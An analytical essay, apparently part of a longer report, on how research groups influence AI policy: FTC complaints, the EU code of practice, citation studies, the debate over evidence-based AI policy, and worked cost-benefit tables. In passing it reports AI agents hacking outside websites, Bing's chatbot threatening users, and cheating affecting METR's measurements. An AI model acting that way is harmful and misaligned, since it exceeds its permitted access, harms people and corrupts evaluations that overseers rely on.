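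Tran and colleagues' data can't support their conclusion that civil society groups act as "honest brokers", who widen the range of policies a government considers, while businesses advocate for one policy. The researchers did not examine what the citations were for, and a campaign group can cite fifty papers in support of a single policy. Of the 779 commenters in the analysis, 38 accounted for more than half of all citations to a commenter's own work, and 13 of those 38 were civil society groups. The analysis also left out reports attached to comments, so a company that sent a long technical study may appear to have offered very little.

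Private meetings are much harder to study. In September 2025 GovAI and the British Foreign Policy Group held a closed roundtable of 10 to 15 experts on Britain's position in AI. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. People may speak more frankly this way, but outsiders can't trace an idea from the meeting to a policy. GovAI staff have also advised the European Commission's research centre on the scope of the AI Act. Seconded researchers and donor-funded fellows are closer still to decisions because they work inside government.

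Officials who have no time to read the original research can use an expert synthesis. The best known is the International AI Safety Report, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit in 2023. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) calls it the best synthesis available for AI policy. The 2025 edition had 96 expert authors and an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the OECD, the EU and the UN. The authors judged sources on originality, impact and openness about methods and limitations, and did not require them to be peer reviewed. A second edition followed in February 2026.

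A minister can learn from the report what METR or Epoch AI found without having heard of either. But some of the people who summarise the evidence also produce it. Ben Garfinkel of GovAI and Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch AI, helped write the 2025 edition. They understand the data better than most, but a panel of outsiders might notice its weaknesses sooner.

### An audit, a complaint and a code of practice

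A group that claims to have influenced a decision has to show that officials would have decided differently without it. Three of the best-known claims in this field are hard to test this way.

The first concerns the 2022 audit that could not verify that American agencies had carried out most of their AI requirements. In a February 2024 article, Stanford HAI wrote that Congress had responded to this criticism and to growing media attention by holding hearings and asking agencies for regular updates. It also thought the White House had learned from the audit, because President Biden's 2023 order defined tasks, responsibilities and deadlines much more clearly than earlier orders. Several people who wrote the article had also worked on the audit, so they were judging their own influence.

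Congress knew about the audit. Daniel Ho, who co-wrote it, testified to a Senate committee about AI in government on 16 May 2023. But Congress was also interested in AI for other reasons. Altman testified at the first "Oversight of AI" hearing on the same day, and OpenAI had released ChatGPT a week after the audit's cutoff date. Congress would have held hearings on AI in 2023 without the audit. The audit more plausibly led legislators to ask about compliance, a subject that ChatGPT did little to publicise.

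The audit's effect on the 2023 order is less certain. White House lawyers could have written clearer duties without reading it, and only their drafts or their own accounts could show whether it influenced them. The best evidence of influence comes from smaller changes at the agencies that dealt with their missing inventories soon after the first findings appeared. Some may have been about to publish anyway, but the timing fits, and the audit had criticised exactly this failure.

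In March 2023, CAIDP filed a complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleging that OpenAI's GPT-4 broke the rules against unfair and deceptive practices. Robertson reported in *FTC should stop OpenAI from launching new GPT models* that CAIDP wanted the FTC to stop OpenAI from releasing new GPT models. CAIDP also asked for independent assessments of OpenAI's products. Much of its evidence came from OpenAI's published account of GPT-4's risks, so the complaint brought existing evidence to an agency with the power to act on it.

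*ChatGPT maker OpenAI probed by FTC* (Hamilton, 2023) reports that in July 2023 the FTC was investigating whether OpenAI had broken consumer protection law by scraping public data and publishing false information. The investigation began within four months of CAIDP's request for one. But OpenAI kept releasing GPT models, and the investigation has led to no publicly known finding or penalty. EPIC, an American privacy group, filed another complaint about OpenAI with the FTC in October 2024.

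The FTC might well have investigated without CAIDP. Its chair at the time, Lina Khan, was already arguing publicly that the agency should police AI, and regulators elsewhere were moving faster. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT around the time CAIDP complained. RTTNews reports that OpenAI restored the service after agreeing to add age checks and to let European users keep their personal data out of training. The Italian regulator got these changes within weeks, using its powers under EU privacy law. A request published on MuckRock's *FTC Investigation of OpenAI* page seeks the FTC's final reports and communications, which could show whether staff used CAIDP's complaint.

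A newer FTC investigation is even harder to credit to CAIDP. On 30 September 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* (Washenko, 2026) reported subpoenas two weeks later. The companies had recently disclosed that their AI agents hacked outside websites, which is a much more likely cause than CAIDP's complaint from three and a half years earlier.

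GovAI's part in the EU code of practice was more direct. The European Commission appointed Markus Anderljung, GovAI's director of policy and research, as a vice-chair of the working group on how developers of the riskiest models should manage risk internally. He helped write the text, while most outside groups could only comment on drafts. The code's safety chapter requires signatories to write and follow a safety framework, and GovAI had published research and advised companies on such frameworks.

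However, the AI Act had already called for a code, so the Commission would have appointed someone else if Anderljung had declined. Many developers had also promised to write safety frameworks before the drafting began. He is more likely to have influenced details, such as how a company should define an unacceptable risk. A drafting role is strong evidence that someone had the opportunity to influence a rule, but not of what that person changed. The successive drafts are public and show when each requirement appeared, but not who proposed it.

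### What citations show

Because private influence is hard to trace, researchers often count citations instead. Kim, Furnas and Wang (2026), in *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States*, did this for 231 American think tanks. They started with more than 1.8 million policy documents, published between January 1998 and September 2021, from Overton, a database that records what each document cites. They called a document science-based if it cited at least one scientific publication, a low threshold that a report with one journal article among a hundred footnotes would meet.

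The science-based documents that government bodies cited came most often from think tanks, while the documents with no scientific references came mostly from other government bodies. In Congress, think tanks supplied close to 58% of the science-based documents cited. An outside organisation has therefore already selected much of the research that reaches legislators this way.

The researchers then classified the think tanks by ideology, using their positions on bills, membership of a conservative network and mission statements. They counted 72 as left-leaning, 49 as right-leaning and 104 as neither. (These add up to 225, so six seem to have no classification.) The regression results show how citations by congressional committees changed with the party in control:

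| When Democrats control the chamber | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of citing a left-leaning think tank | 51% higher | 38% higher |
| Odds of citing a right-leaning think tank | 20% lower | No clear difference |

Kim and colleagues conclude that committees cite think tanks aligned with the party in power. The evidence for this is good among left-leaning think tanks, but among right-leaning ones it is barely statistically significant in the House and absent in the Senate.

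Think tanks also cite their own side more often. Left-leaning ones cited each other about ten times as often as they cited right-leaning ones, while right-leaning ones cited each other a little over twice as often as they cited the left. There are more left-leaning think tanks to cite, but that alone would make the left's ratio only about 1.5. The left's preference for its own side grew over the period, while the right's showed no clear trend.

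Documents that cited research were less likely to cite their own side, especially if the research was highly cited. They mostly turned to organisations with no clear ideology, such as RAND, rather than to their opponents. Less divisive subjects may also attract more research, so this doesn't show that adding scientific references makes a think tank less partisan. The data cover all areas of policy and end more than a year before ChatGPT came out, so they are limited evidence about AI policy today.

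Citations are weak evidence of influence. An official can decide first and look for a supporting report afterwards, or cite a report in order to reject it. Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, which Tran and colleagues summarise, found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies cite comments partly to build a record they can defend in court. Anyone who measured influence by counting citations would count all of these as successes for the commenters.

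Counting citations also misses other kinds of influence. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that think tanks can influence policy through private briefings, lobbying, the media and staff who move into government. A fellow who persuades a senator to drop a clause may have more effect than a report with fifty citations. A better method would be to ask officials what changed their minds, without first naming any report, and then check their answers against drafts and emails. This is slow, and few think tanks have much reason to fund research that might show they made no difference.

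### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Even when evidence reaches the right people, they may disagree about whether it is enough. In September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models, and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". At about the same time, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 co-authors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policy.

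They wanted research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. Restricting a model may achieve little if a terrorist can find the same instructions in a library. They also proposed lists of possible risks and policies, and a plan for which policies to use in which circumstances.

There is a good case for caution about policies that are hard to reverse, such as California's compute threshold, which only a new law can change. Better evidence about training compute in 2025 might have led legislators to choose a different number or a more flexible rule.

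Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that a high standard of evidence can prevent governments from getting that evidence. They gave several reasons why the existing research is likely to miss some risks. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers can measure explicit insults more easily than subtle bias, and a record of safe use is weak evidence about rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger, for instance, had completed nine flights before it exploded in 1986.

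Casper and colleagues also argued that the AI industry shapes the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, the field's leading research conference. They compared this with tobacco and fossil fuels, where companies had funded biased science and called for more research to delay regulation. They pointed out that the 2024 article didn't disclose that five of its 17 authors had company ties. One was a vice-president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI or data companies.

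The criticism about disclosure is fair. The authors later added a note saying that some of them had other affiliations, without naming the companies. A fuller version of their argument in 2025 did list such ties. But a conflict of interest doesn't make an argument wrong, and several signatories had none. The comparison with tobacco also has limits. By 1965 there was strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, and the industry denied it, while evidence for some of the worst risks from AI is scarce. The tobacco history shows that companies can abuse a demand for proof, but it doesn't show that everyone who demands proof is stalling.

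Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their systems, such as a ban on selling a certain model. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to register models, assess risks or report incidents. Weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule that would produce more evidence. The researchers list 15 process goals and check seven jurisdictions against them. In February 2025, the EU fully met nine, while the United States and Britain each met only one, which was to have an AI safety institute.

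Casper and colleagues call the downside of registering models "practically negligible" compared with the risks of AI. That seems fair for a registration form, but their list also includes independent risk assessments, which need secure access and skilled staff. Process rules can also produce useless documents, like the American agency plan that had "None" in every section. Casper and colleagues partly anticipate this by proposing that courts compare a developer's documents with those of its peers, which would give companies a reason to avoid unusually thin records.

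### Where the two sides have moved

By mid-2025 the two sides wanted many of the same things. The fuller version of the 2024 argument included proposals for testing before release, more disclosure by large developers, incident monitoring and legal protection for outside researchers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) accepted predictions and modelling as evidence alongside harm that had already happened, and warned that the opportunity to set rules early would not last. Governor Newsom had commissioned the report after his veto, and in September 2025 he signed SB 53, which requires some developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The law mostly regulates process, which is close to what Casper and colleagues had recommended.

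Bommasani and Casper both helped write the 2025 International AI Safety Report, so the dispute was never quite between two separate groups. They still differ on how long to wait before adopting stricter rules and how much to trust industry-linked research.

Bommasani now thinks the main gap is in scientific consensus. He proposes that NeurIPS build it, taking lessons from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body whose authors argue until they agree or record how uncertain they are. NeurIPS relies heavily on industry money, and he acknowledges the concern about industry influence, but he thinks the conference can manage it much as it handles reviewers' conflicts of interest. That may be optimistic, because main sponsors are harder to replace than a conflicted reviewer. The IPCC has also produced only six major assessments in 37 years, while the hardest tier of the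 FrontierMath benchmark lasted 14 months. An AI panel would have to work much faster or confine itself to questions whose answers change slowly.

Other research partly supports Casper and colleagues. Tran and colleagues say that businesses cite little evidence, which conflicts with the industry's own calls for evidence-based policy. This is suggestive, but the business comments they studied came from many kinds of firms, and the ones demanding evidence may not be the ones that cited little. A study of American state policy reports, *Regulating AI* (2026), found that industry had disproportionate influence and that the reports hardly considered slowing or refusing AI. The study points to the precautionary principle, under which a technology's promoters would have to show that its benefits justify its spread. Applied strictly, that principle has the same fault as a demand for proof of harm,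 because it could block a useful medical tool for years while its makers gathered evidence.

### When waiting is worth the cost

Whether to wait for more evidence depends on what it would change and what happens in the meantime. Suppose an AI product may be causing harm that would eventually cost £100 million. A £20 million safeguard would prevent all of it. Officials think there is a 30% chance the harm is real, and a one-year study costing £1 million would establish whether it is.

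| Choice | Cost if the harm is real | Cost if it isn't | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | £100m | £0 | £30m |
| Introduce the safeguard now | £20m | £20m | £20m |
| Study first, with £10m of harm during the year | £31m | £1m | £10m |
| Study first, with £60m of harm during the year | £81m | £1m | £25m |

If the harm builds up slowly, the study is well worth waiting for, because it will probably save the cost of an unnecessary safeguard. If most of the harm comes in the first year, officials should act at once. Waiting is worthwhile if the harm during that year is below about £43 million. This threshold falls to £22.5 million if the study has a 20% chance of giving the wrong answer, so weaker studies justify less delay.

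People who disagree about the risk can still agree on what to do. If the harm during the year would be £10 million, the study is the cheapest of the three choices for anyone who puts the chance of harm between about 1.4% and 63%. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) similarly recommends that, when the evidence leaves several credible possibilities, an assessor ask whether the same action would be justified under each. It also recommends that the evidence required depend on how severe and reversible the consequences are and what alternatives exist.

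A rule that officials can easily reverse needs less evidence. Suppose the safeguard's £20 million cost is spread evenly over ten years. Officials could introduce it now, run the study, and drop the safeguard after a year if the harm turned out not to be real. That would cost £8.4 million on average, compared with £9.4 million for waiting for the study, assuming £10 million of harm during that year. The advantage disappears if companies pay most of the cost at the start, or if legislators fail to repeal the rule.

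The example also shows when Casper and colleagues' process rules would help. If £50 million of the harm would happen during the year of study, waiting would cost £22 million on average, slightly more than acting now. Suppose requiring companies to report incidents costs £2 million and lets officials prevent half of that year's harm. Waiting with the reporting rule in place would then cost £16.5 million on average, less than acting now or waiting without the rule.

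Officials rarely have such numbers for real decisions. For the worst risks, experts may disagree about the probability by a factor of a hundred, and there could be no conclusive evidence until a disaster happens. But officials can still ask whether any likely result of further research would change their decision. For example, METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. If a minister would require incident reports at both the lowest and the highest estimate, there is no reason to delay the rule until METR has a better estimate.
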